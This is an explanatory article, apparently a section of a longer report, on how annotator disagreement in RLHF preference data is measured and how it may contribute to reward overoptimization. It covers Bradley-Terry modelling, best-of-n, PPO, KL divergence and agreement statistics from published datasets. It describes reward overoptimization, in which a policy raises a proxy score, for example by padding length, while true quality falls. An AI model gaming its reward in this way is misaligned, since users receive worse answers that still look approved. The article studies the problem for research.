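# Annotator disagreement in preference datasets and its role in reproducing reward overoptimization

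## From human comparisons to an over-optimized reward model

A preference dataset records people's judgements about which of two texts is better. Developers of language models use these datasets in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers more like the ones people choose. The people who make the judgements, called annotators or raters, often disagree with each other, and the same person may choose differently on another day. RLHF trains the model to raise a numerical score that stands in for human approval. This can lead to reward overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising past some point while the answers get worse. Because the score is derived from the annotators' choices, their disagreement may be related to this failure.

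Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took its modern form in work on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The method was meant for tasks where a person can recognize good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to many kinds of instructions, producing OpenAI's InstructGPT models. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence that developers call post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes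 it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is used largely for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

### One comparison, one label

Before collecting comparisons, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers so that it can follow instructions. This model then writes two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator says which is best.

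Stiennon and colleagues give an example of a hard comparison between two summaries of a post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary conveyed the gist but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed. The second was accurate but missed most of the point. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second.

Each choice of this kind becomes one record containing the prompt, the two responses and a binary label for the winner. The record omits how close the choice was and why the annotator made it. If only one of those seven people had seen the pair, the dataset would show a win for one summary and no trace of the other opinion. Some designs keep a little more information. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a choice for each, or as impossible to compare, which excluded the pair.

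Preference datasets usually contain thousands of labels. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time to gather comparisons faster. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but those 36 labels are far from independent because they come from the same ranking. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept each prompt's pairs together during training.

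### The Bradley-Terry model

Paying people to judge every response a language model writes during training would cost too much, so developers use the labels to train a second model, the reward model. This is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a given prompt and response.

The labels are choices and the output is a score, so something has to connect the two. The standard connection is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), it sets

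P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so annotators should choose A in about 73 comparisons out of 100. Equal rewards give 50 out of 100, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. As in chess, only the difference matters. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same probabilities as 2 and 1, so developers can set the zero point anywhere.

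Training uses the same formula to infer rewards from the annotators' choices. It minimises a loss, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the rewards differ by 1 in favour of A, the loss is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B. Training on a label for A widens the gap between the rewards, and training on a label for B narrows it. Over many judgements of one pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A equals the share of annotators who chose A. For the wedding-dress summaries that share is 4/7, which corresponds to a reward gap of the logarithm of 4/3, about 0.29.

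The Bradley-Terry model represents disagreement only as a small difference in reward. A 4–3 vote could come from seven people who were each nearly indifferent, or from four who firmly preferred the first summary and three who firmly preferred the second, and the fitted reward would be the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions. Preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number determines them, only differences in that number matter, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who the annotator is. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

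The formula also models plain mistakes poorly. It makes the chance that an annotator picks the worse response shrink towards zero as the gap in reward grows, but a tired or careless person sometimes picks the wrong one however obvious the right one is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%, since half of the random answers go to the worse clip. Under that assumption, a single surprising label affects the fitted rewards less.

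### Two ways to optimize

Once the reward model exists, developers can use it to get responses with higher rewards. Two procedures matter for what follows.

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against the reward model without changing the language model. For each prompt, the language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Raising n applies more optimization. The method is simple but takes a lot of compute, because the language model has to write n responses for each one the user sees.

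Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it changes the language model itself. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in small steps so that responses with high scores become more probable. Then the cycle repeats. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model, so that the quantity PPO maximizes for a prompt x and a response y is

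r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response 1,000 times as probable as it was, the logarithm is 6.9. At β = 0.02 that response loses 0.14 from its reward, and at β = 0.2 it loses 1.4, which is more than the gap between A and B in the example above. Stiennon and colleagues say the term is meant to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep responses close to those the reward model saw in its own training.

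### How far a model has moved

The average of that logarithm over responses sampled from the optimized model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the optimized model concentrates on responses that were rare under the starting model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, a model that wrote only the best-scoring half of the starting model's responses, each twice as probable as before, would have a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Keeping only the best quarter gives 1.39 nats.

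Best-of-n has no β and no training steps, yet it also shifts the distribution of responses, and the usual formula for the distance is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

A response's rank u is the probability that a fresh response from the starting model scores lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is highest near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

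For n = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For n = 1,024, it gives 6.93 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, the same distance as keeping only the top 1/377 of the starting model's output. Distance grows slowly as n increases. Taking 64 times as many samples, from 16 to 1,024, adds about 4.1 nats, and each further doubling adds about 0.7.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely. However large n becomes, selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a distance of 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice among the n, which is generally true for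 responses of a paragraph or more but not for one-word answers. At n = 1,024, the proof guarantees a close match only if every individual response has a probability far below one in a million.

KL distances also can't be compared directly across optimization methods. PPO requires a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward, so 6 nats under PPO does not mean the same amount of optimization as 6 nats under best-of-n.

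### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The reward model's score, which best-of-n or PPO increases, is called the proxy reward. To check whether the responses are good, as developers want, an experiment needs a second standard that the optimizer does not use, called the gold reward. Researchers may ask people to compare the optimized model's responses with those of a fixed reference model and report the win rate, the share of comparisons that the optimized model wins. They may also have a panel of prompted language models judge the responses, or treat a larger reward model's scores as the truth.

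Overoptimization is the regime in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. As optimization increases, both rewards at first climb together from the starting model's level. The gold reward then peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, and with enough optimization the responses can end up worse than the starting model's. A gap alone between the two rewards is less serious, because the responses may still be improving, even if by less than the proxy reward suggests. Further optimization becomes harmful once the gold reward starts to fall, which is hard to detect because only the proxy reward is visible during optimization.

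Stiennon and colleagues explain the downturn in the gold curve by pointing out that a reward model has limited capacity and is trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of responses. Its scores may track quality well within that range, but optimization shifts the output towards responses unlike any that an annotator judged, where the scores are unreliable. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and an optimizer will keep lengthening answers well after the extra words stop helping.

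The gold standard can also be wrong. Annotators may choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted, so an optimizer can satisfy their labels perfectly and still miss what they intended. If an experiment's gold reward comes from the same kind of judge, this failure will not show up as a drop in that reward.

Annotators disagree, and their disagreement enters the reward model through the labels, although a reward model trained on a narrow set of comparisons could go wrong in this way even if they all agreed. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulation of the whole pipeline, that this variability partly causes overoptimization by degrading the reward model. This can be doubted because the Bradley-Terry model allows for some split votes, and truly random errors should average out given enough labels. The question is whether annotator disagreement contributes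 to the fall in gold reward or whether the curve would turn down at the same point without it.

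## What an agreement rate measures

How much annotator disagreement could contribute to overoptimization depends partly on how many labels in a preference dataset are wrong. Counting them directly would require a known right answer for every pair, which nobody has. Researchers can instead measure the agreement rate, which is how often two judgements of the same pair match. Estimating an error rate from it requires assumptions that often fail in preference data.

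### Whose judgements coincide

Papers use the word "agreement" for several comparisons, the most common being between two annotators. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which collected human judgements on the 80 MT-bench questions, defines it as the probability that two different, randomly chosen people agree on a randomly chosen question. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, define it for a fixed group as the share of items that a pair of annotators labelled alike, averaged over all pairs.

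Other papers measure how often annotators agree with the researchers who wrote their instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this rate separately because early work on language models found that paid labelers' choices did not match the researchers' goals. The 77% that the survey quotes from Stiennon and colleagues is a rate of agreement with researchers. Annotators who agreed perfectly with each other could still score badly on this measure if they had all misread the instructions.

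Agreement with a majority vote is generally higher than agreement with one other person. In the 4–3 vote on the wedding-dress summaries, two of the seven people drawn at random agree only 43% of the time (9 of the 21 possible pairs), but one person drawn at random sides with the majority 57% of the time. In groups of three choosing between two responses, 77% agreement between individuals means that 88.5% of votes match their group's majority. Part of that increase occurs because each vote counts toward the majority it is compared with. AlpacaFarm's measure of annotator variance avoids this by comparing a held-out vote with the majority of three others.

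Annotators can also disagree with their own earlier answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of preference scores, the median annotator gave clearly different scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts. Some of those differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman mention annotators who retracted some of their own metaphor labels when asked to look again after four to eight weeks. Repeating questions can help separate heterogeneity from within-annotator inconsistency, because two people with firm and opposite tastes would repeat their own answers while always disagreeing with each other, whereas careless people would be inconsistent with themselves as well as each other.

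### Ties and graded scales

The agreement rate also depends on the options annotators have. The 58 people who judged MT-bench answers, mostly graduate students, could call a tie. They agreed 63% of the time with ties counted and 81% with ties excluded, compared with 33% and 50% for random choice. Most of their disagreement was about whether there was a difference worth recording. The vote counts imply that in about 24% of comparisons one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner, while in about 13% the two judges picked opposite winners.

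*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared specially trained in-house annotators with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged whether the first response in each of 209 pairs was better, the same or worse. Their verdicts matched on 70% of pairs and were opposite on 4.5%. Counting only samples marked better or worse, the figures were 77% and 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% of this smaller set were presumably pairs that one group called "the same". Without those, the two groups picked the same winner 92% of the time. The same annotations can therefore give an agreement rate of 70%, 77% or 92%, depending on how ties are treated.

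This makes it risky to compare agreement rates across papers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models acting as judges had the same majority preference on 22 of 29 questions, or 76%. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 81% for MT-bench's human judges, because the 81% leaves out ties. In three of the seven disagreements, one model declared a tie while the other picked a winner. Without those three, the models agree on 22 of 26 questions, or 85%, assuming that none of the 22 was a shared tie. With only 29 questions, the 76% also has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

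Some preference datasets record how much better one response is than the other, and finer scales produce fewer exact matches. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an image-labelling study, pairs of people grading visibility gave the same label 47% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. The annotator whose labels served as the reference relabelled 232 frames three months later and changed 54% of the labels. Of the frames that received a visibility class both times, 89% kept the same good-or-poor verdict. Preference scales probably behave similarly, since two people can be sure which response is better and still disagree about whether it is slightly or significantly better.

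### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who tossed coins would agree on half of all two-way choices. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, judge the same 100 pairs of responses, with these invented counts:

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses A** | 40 | 13 | 53 |
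| **Ana chooses B** | 10 | 37 | 47 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 40 + 37 = 77 of the 100 pairs. If each had chosen A just as often, but at random, they would both have chosen A on 0.53 × 0.50 = 26.5% of pairs and both chosen B on 0.47 × 0.50 = 23.5%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54.

Kappa falls when one label dominates. Suppose the dataset always lists a stronger model's answer as A, and Ana chooses A on 82 of 100 pairs and Ben on 81. They both choose A on 70 pairs and both choose B on 7, so they still agree on 77, but chance agreement is 70% and kappa drops to 0.24. In preference data, the names A and B are arbitrary, and shuffling the order of the responses would bring kappa back to about 0.54 without changing any judgement. For two-way choices in shuffled order, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds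 no information.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all annotators. *Rating Roulette* (2025) gives MT-bench's human judges a raw agreement of 0.827 and an alpha of 0.478, and argues that the raw figure is inflated. If both numbers come from the same votes, chance agreement must have been about 67%. That percentage may partly reflect the order in which the dataset lists the models. With shuffled responses and no ties, agreement of 0.827 would give an alpha of about 0.65.

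Graded scales usually call for a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a difference of two steps counts four times as much as a difference of one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this version for two datasets with graded preferences and reports values of 0.268 and 0.389. These are not comparable with the 0.54 in the example, which comes from a two-way choice.

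### From agreement to error

In *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues use agreement between annotators, which is measurable, to estimate label noise, whose distribution is typically unknown. The simplest way to do this is to assume that an annotator has the same chance of error on every item, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the one-coin model.

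Suppose each of two raters errs with probability ε on a two-way choice, independently of the other. They agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − ε)², or if both are wrong, which has probability ε². The sum is

agreement = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

For example, two raters who are each right 80% of the time are both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Solving for the error rate gives

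ε = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

The equation has a second solution, 1 − ε, for raters who are usually wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme case of two annotators who always choose the wrong answer and so agree perfectly. The formula therefore also assumes that raters are right more often than not.

If one side of the comparison is always right, every disagreement is an error by the other side, so that side's error rate equals the disagreement rate. The table compares the two cases. All its figures are calculated from the formula, not published estimates.

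| Observed agreement | Error rate if both raters err equally often | Error rate if one side is always right | Agreement between two raters who both have the error rate in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 13% | 23% | 65% |
| 75% | 15% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 73% | 16% | 27% | 61% |
| 63% | 24.5% | 37% | 53% |

When agreement is measured between annotators and researchers, the annotators' error rate may lie between the values in the two error columns. If researchers err on 5% of pairs, 77% agreement implies an annotator error rate of 20%. The conversion from agreement to error rate applies only to two-way choices. MT-bench's 63% counts ties as a third option, so the last row does not apply to it.

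### Disagreement rates and flip rates

The disagreement rate between two raters is usually higher than each rater's error rate, because either of them may be wrong, but the two rates are often confused. If two people disagree on 25% of pairs, the formula gives each of them an error rate of about 15%. Researchers who want to imitate such people by flipping labels at random would need to flip about 15% of them. If they flip 25%, two simulated raters agree on only 62.5% of pairs, rather than 75%.

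Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, cite disagreement rates of around 25% among human annotators and mislabel 25% of their simulated dataset to match. Their noisy labels agree with error-free labels 75% of the time, whereas the human rate compares annotators who all make errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also cites human agreement rates before flipping labels, but varies the flip rate.

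Passonneau and Carpenter seem to confuse accuracy with agreement in an example meant to show how kappa can mislead. They take two annotators who are each 90% accurate on items of which 95% belong to one category, and calculate a kappa of −0.053 by using 90% as the agreement rate. If errors were independent and equally likely in both categories, the annotators would agree 82% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.25. That is still low for such accurate annotators, so Passonneau and Carpenter's point about skewed labels holds.

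### Where the conversion breaks down

The conversion assumes that errors are independent, that all pairs are equally hard and that every pair has a right answer, but preference data can violate any of these assumptions.

Errors are not independent if annotators share a bias. In the MT-bench study, which tested language models as judges, researchers took 23 answers containing lists and padded each list with a rephrased copy of itself, adding no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%). They must have made the same wrong choice at least 19 times, and the formula would count that agreement as accuracy. A smaller bias shared by human annotators would also make the estimated error rate too low. If all annotators wrongly choose the longer response on 10% of pairs and err independently on 13% of the rest, their agreement rate is nearly 80%.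 The formula converts that to an error rate of about 11.5%, while the true rate is about 22%.

Shared bias also complicates comparisons between human and automated judges. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, the automated judge agreed with individual annotators more often than two annotators agreed with each other. If errors are independent, this means the judge errs less than the annotators do. But it could also happen if the judge shared a superficial preference with most annotators.

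Some pairs are much harder than others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two annotators should agree about 61% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 91% when they differ by 3. In the MT-bench data, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes preference noise as typically dependent on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

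Beigman Klebanov and Beigman model this by dividing items into easy ones, on which everyone agrees, and hard ones, on which everyone tosses a coin. When both kinds of item have the same mix of labels, kappa estimates the share of easy items. Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.54 would mean that 54% of the pairs are easy and 46% are hard. If the hard pairs have right answers, each annotator gets half of them wrong, for an overall error rate of 23%, which equals the disagreement rate and is well above the 13% from the formula.

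These two cases are the limits. If errors are independent and annotators do no worse than chance on any pair, 77% agreement implies an average error rate between 13% and 23%. Under the same assumptions, 25% disagreement can mean that 25% of labels are wrong only if annotators choose at random on half the pairs and make no errors on the other half. Flipping 25% of labels at random doesn't reproduce that pattern, because it also corrupts the easy pairs.

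The assumption that each item has a right answer is the hardest to defend. Methods that treat disagreement as noise assume one objective label per item, as *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports preference noise above 20% in many datasets, but also argues that samples have no ground-truth label because annotators differ. Without such a label, it is unclear what "noise" means. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement they examined to individual preferences rather than annotator errors. *NUTMEG* (2025) finds that standard annotation models, which assume one correct label, infer a minority group's labels less accurately as that group diverges from the majority.

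Suppose 60% of annotators firmly prefer short answers and 40% firmly prefer long ones. Two annotators chosen at random agree 52% of the time, and the formula converts this into an error rate of 40%, although nobody has made a mistake. Asking everyone the same questions again would show that they disagree because their preferences differ, since each annotator would repeat their choices.

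## Agreement rates reported for preference datasets

Published agreement rates for choosing between two responses mostly fall between 60% and 80%, where random choice would give 50%. The datasets differ in who the annotators were, what the researchers asked them and which pairs they compared, so a higher rate doesn't by itself mean the annotators were more careful.

The earliest figures here come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Workers at the labelling company Scale AI chose the most positive of four story continuations or the best of four summaries of Reddit posts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the helpful-harmless data of the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and at each turn chose the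 more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one if their task was to provoke bad behaviour. For *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, both from 2024, have several annotators for each pair, and their kappas come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Year | Who was compared | Scale | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
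| Ziegler and colleagues, both tasks | 2019 | Researchers with each other | Best of four | About 60% |
| Same, story continuations | 2019 | Researchers with labelers | Best of four | 38% |
| Same, Reddit summaries | 2019 | Researchers with labelers | Best of four | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries by one model | 2020 | Labelers with researchers | Two-way, indifference excluded | 77% ± 2% |
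| Same | 2020 | Researchers with each other | Same | 73% ± 4% |
| Same project, whole training set | 2020 | Labelers with researchers (estimate) | Same | 73% ± 3% |
| Same | 2020 | Labelers with each other | Two-way | 72% |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2022 | Training labelers with each other | Preference between responses | 72.6% ± 1.5% |
| Same | 2022 | Held-out labelers with each other | Same | 77.3% ± 1.3% |
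| Helpful-harmless (Bai and colleagues) | 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | Two-way, weakest preferences excluded | About 63% |
| MT-bench | 2023 | Two people | Two-way or tie | 63%; 81% without ties |
| Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) | 2023 | Crowdworkers with each other | One overall preference | 61.65% |
| Same | 2023 | Same | Helpfulness alone; safety alone | 69.00%; 66.53% |
| In-house data in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | 2024 | Trained annotators with the general public | Better, same or worse | 70%; 77% on better/worse items |
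| MultiPref | 2024 | Four annotators per pair | Slight or significant preference, or tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Three to five annotators per pair | Difference between two 1–5 scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 |

AlpacaFarm's human annotators, at 66%, fall in the same range.

### Four options instead of two

The 2019 figures look much lower than the rest partly because random guessing among four texts gives only 25% agreement. Correcting for chance allows a rough comparison. The researchers' 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.47, which is equivalent to a two-way agreement rate of about 73%. The labelers' 46% on summaries corresponds to about 64%, and their 38% on story continuations to about 59%. The conversion is approximate because two people who agree on the best two texts but put them in opposite orders count as disagreeing completely.

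On this scale, researchers agreed with each other about as often in 2019 as in 2020, while their agreement with hired labelers on Reddit summaries rose from about 64% to 73%. Ziegler and colleagues didn't expect agreement near 100%, because their comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the texts were similar. Even people who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent often disagreed.

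### Training and screening the annotators

Scale's workers had about 100 example comparisons and written instructions to learn from. The researchers disagreed with each other so often that they had trouble checking the workers' labels, since a label that differed from a researcher's was not necessarily a mistake.

Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their labelers. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and dismissed the workers who performed worst. Each labeler also spent 10–20% of their time on questions from a shared pool, so the team could compare labelers and show them where they had disagreed. This closer work with labelers may account for much of the rise from 64% to 73%, but the team also used larger models, collected comparisons in large batches and asked for two-way choices.

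"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" reports that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 77% is often quoted for the whole dataset, but it covers only comparisons between summaries from one 1.3-billion-parameter model, where the researchers had done most of their own labeling. The estimate of labeler-researcher agreement for the full training set is 73%. The 77% also doesn't show that labelers followed the researchers' standard better than the researchers did. The paper's ± values are standard errors, and the four-point difference between the 77% and the researchers' agreement with each other is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points.

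In the InstructGPT study, held-out labelers hired without screening agreed with each other more often than the screened training labelers did, 77.3% to 72.6%. Both groups came from the same vendors. The training labelers had passed a test of their ability to spot harmful outputs and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the selection also favoured people whose labels matched the researchers'. If the ± values are standard errors and the samples are independent, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A likelier one is that the two groups judged different comparisons. The held-out labelers produced none of the training data and may have seen more pairs in which one model was clearly better. Selecting people who agree with researchers also doesn't guarantee that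 they will agree with each other on new prompts.

Bai and colleagues chose not to filter on agreement. They identified about 20 crowdworkers who had produced some 80% of the data and assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, reasoning that people who write well and ask interesting questions probably also judge answers well. They largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

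When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, with a margin of error of about five points either way. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The agreement rate for the whole dataset could therefore be somewhat higher. It is still low, given that the researchers had already removed every comparison marked with the weakest available preference.

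### Asking one question or two

Most differences between the rows of the table have several possible causes. *Safe RLHF* is an exception, because Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label responses from the same round of data collection in two ways. The workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

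The single question was especially difficult because many prompts came from safety datasets, where the more complete answer can also be the more dangerous one. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and the other gives a well-organized answer, so an annotator choosing the better one must first decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. It is unclear how far splitting the question would raise agreement on ordinary prompts, where the two qualities rarely conflict.

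The paper also reports that researchers approved at least 90% of the labels when the questions were separate, and under 80% with the single preference. A 90% rate is too high to come from researchers independently choosing a response and checking for a match. If two randomly chosen workers agree on 69% of two-way choices, the conversion formula in the previous section implies that workers can match any fixed set of answers on at most 81% of the same pairs, on average, even if the researchers make no errors. The researchers could have reached 90% by looking at the existing labels and accepting those that seemed defensible, including some on pairs where they would have accepted either choice.

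### Close pairs

Agreement also depends on how similar the two responses are. Stiennon and colleagues found that the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when comparing two varied samples from a single model trained by reinforcement learning. The most proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time when comparing a sample from a weaker model with a summary written by a person.

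That range reflects differences between labelers as well as between pairs, but the researchers' agreement with each other varied almost as much. Their agreement was about 65% on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on those they had discussed, though in discussion they may have corrected mistakes or simply persuaded each other.

Training data for reward models contains many close pairs, because developers often sample both responses from the same model. The problem may get worse as models improve. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and found that it became less accurate as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good replies are harder to tell apart, that the training data contains few of them, and that two good replies usually have similar scores. They tested a reward model, not people, but the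 first and third reasons should also apply to human annotators. If so, agreement will be lowest on pairs of highly optimized responses, which are also the pairs developers need labeled to correct a reward model during optimization.

### Removing disputed pairs

Dataset builders can raise the agreement rate by leaving out pairs that annotators disagreed on. The public version of HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs and excludes those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues calculated the kappa of 0.389 from the individual annotations for about 12,000 pairs, including the excluded ones. The public version would presumably have a higher kappa.

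Removing pairs that annotators disagree on can greatly increase the agreement rate. Suppose three people judge each of 12,000 pairs, and two of them chosen at random agree 70% of the time. A developer then removes 2,000 pairs on which the three split two to one. Two people chosen at random agree only a third of the time on those pairs, so the agreement rate on the remaining 10,000 is about 77%.

Selecting pairs for disagreement lowers the agreement rate. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* reports a drop from 70% agreement between its trained and public annotators to 64% between the trained annotators and GPT-4. But according to the appendix, the 85 examples given to GPT-4 were chosen with a focus on cases where the two human groups had disagreed. The public annotators agreed with GPT-4 on only 44% of these examples. Neither figure measures how often GPT-4 would agree with people on ordinary pairs.

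A higher agreement rate also doesn't necessarily produce a better reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labels that workers had given with low confidence, their reward model was less accurate, even though those labels were less useful than the confident ones. Leaving out workers with poor agreement rates didn't help either.

### Several votes on the same pair

Collecting more votes per comparison should reduce any disagreement caused by random error. On comparisons that several people had labeled, Stiennon and colleagues found that single labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, while the majority vote of three labelers agreed 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair, to cover more pairs for the same effort.

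This five-point gain helps distinguish between the two extreme cases in the previous section. If everyone agreed on the easy pairs and chose randomly on the hard ones, taking a majority vote would leave the rate at 72%. If every pair were equally hard and all judges erred independently, each would be right about 83% of the time, and the majority would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The reported 77% is much closer to the second case, although the paper gives no margin of error. Sincere differences in taste could produce the same numbers, so the minority votes were not necessarily mistakes.

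Datasets with several votes per pair can also show the share of pairs on which any annotators disagreed, but this share rises with the number of annotators. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer the other. Two annotators would then disagree on 32% of pairs, while a group of four would fail to be unanimous on 59%. Zhang and colleagues classify 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 as having "diverging preferences". They include a pair if annotators favoured different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often two annotators disagree.

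Which dataset has more disagreement also depends on how disagreement is defined. If it includes only pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, the rate is 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. The rating scales may explain part of this. MultiPref's annotators compared the responses directly and said whether their favourite was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and a difference of two points or more counts as a significant preference.

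### No clear rise since 2019

Agreement does not rise steadily over time in these figures. Agreement between researchers and hired labelers was equivalent to about 64% on Reddit summaries in 2019. It was 73% in 2020 and about 63% on Anthropic's dialogues in 2022. Agreement between annotators was 72% in 2020, 73% and 77% for InstructGPT in 2022, and between 62% and 69% for *Safe RLHF* in 2023. The MT-bench figure of 81% is higher mainly because it excludes ties. The kappas for the two 2024 datasets use graded scales and have no equivalent among these percentages.

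Annotation may have improved without raising these agreement rates, because the task has become harder. Ouyang and colleagues note that their prompts covered a much broader range than the earlier work on summaries and sometimes touched on controversial subjects. Researchers would have to give the same pairs to different groups of annotators to tell whether a difference in agreement comes from the annotators or the pairs. Stiennon and colleagues ran a related check within their project by including comparisons between a fixed model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often the model's summaries won would have indicated a change in the labelers' standards, but that rate stayed about constant. This shows that the group's overall preference was stable, but individual labelers could still have disagreed as much as before.

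### Two tables of noise rates

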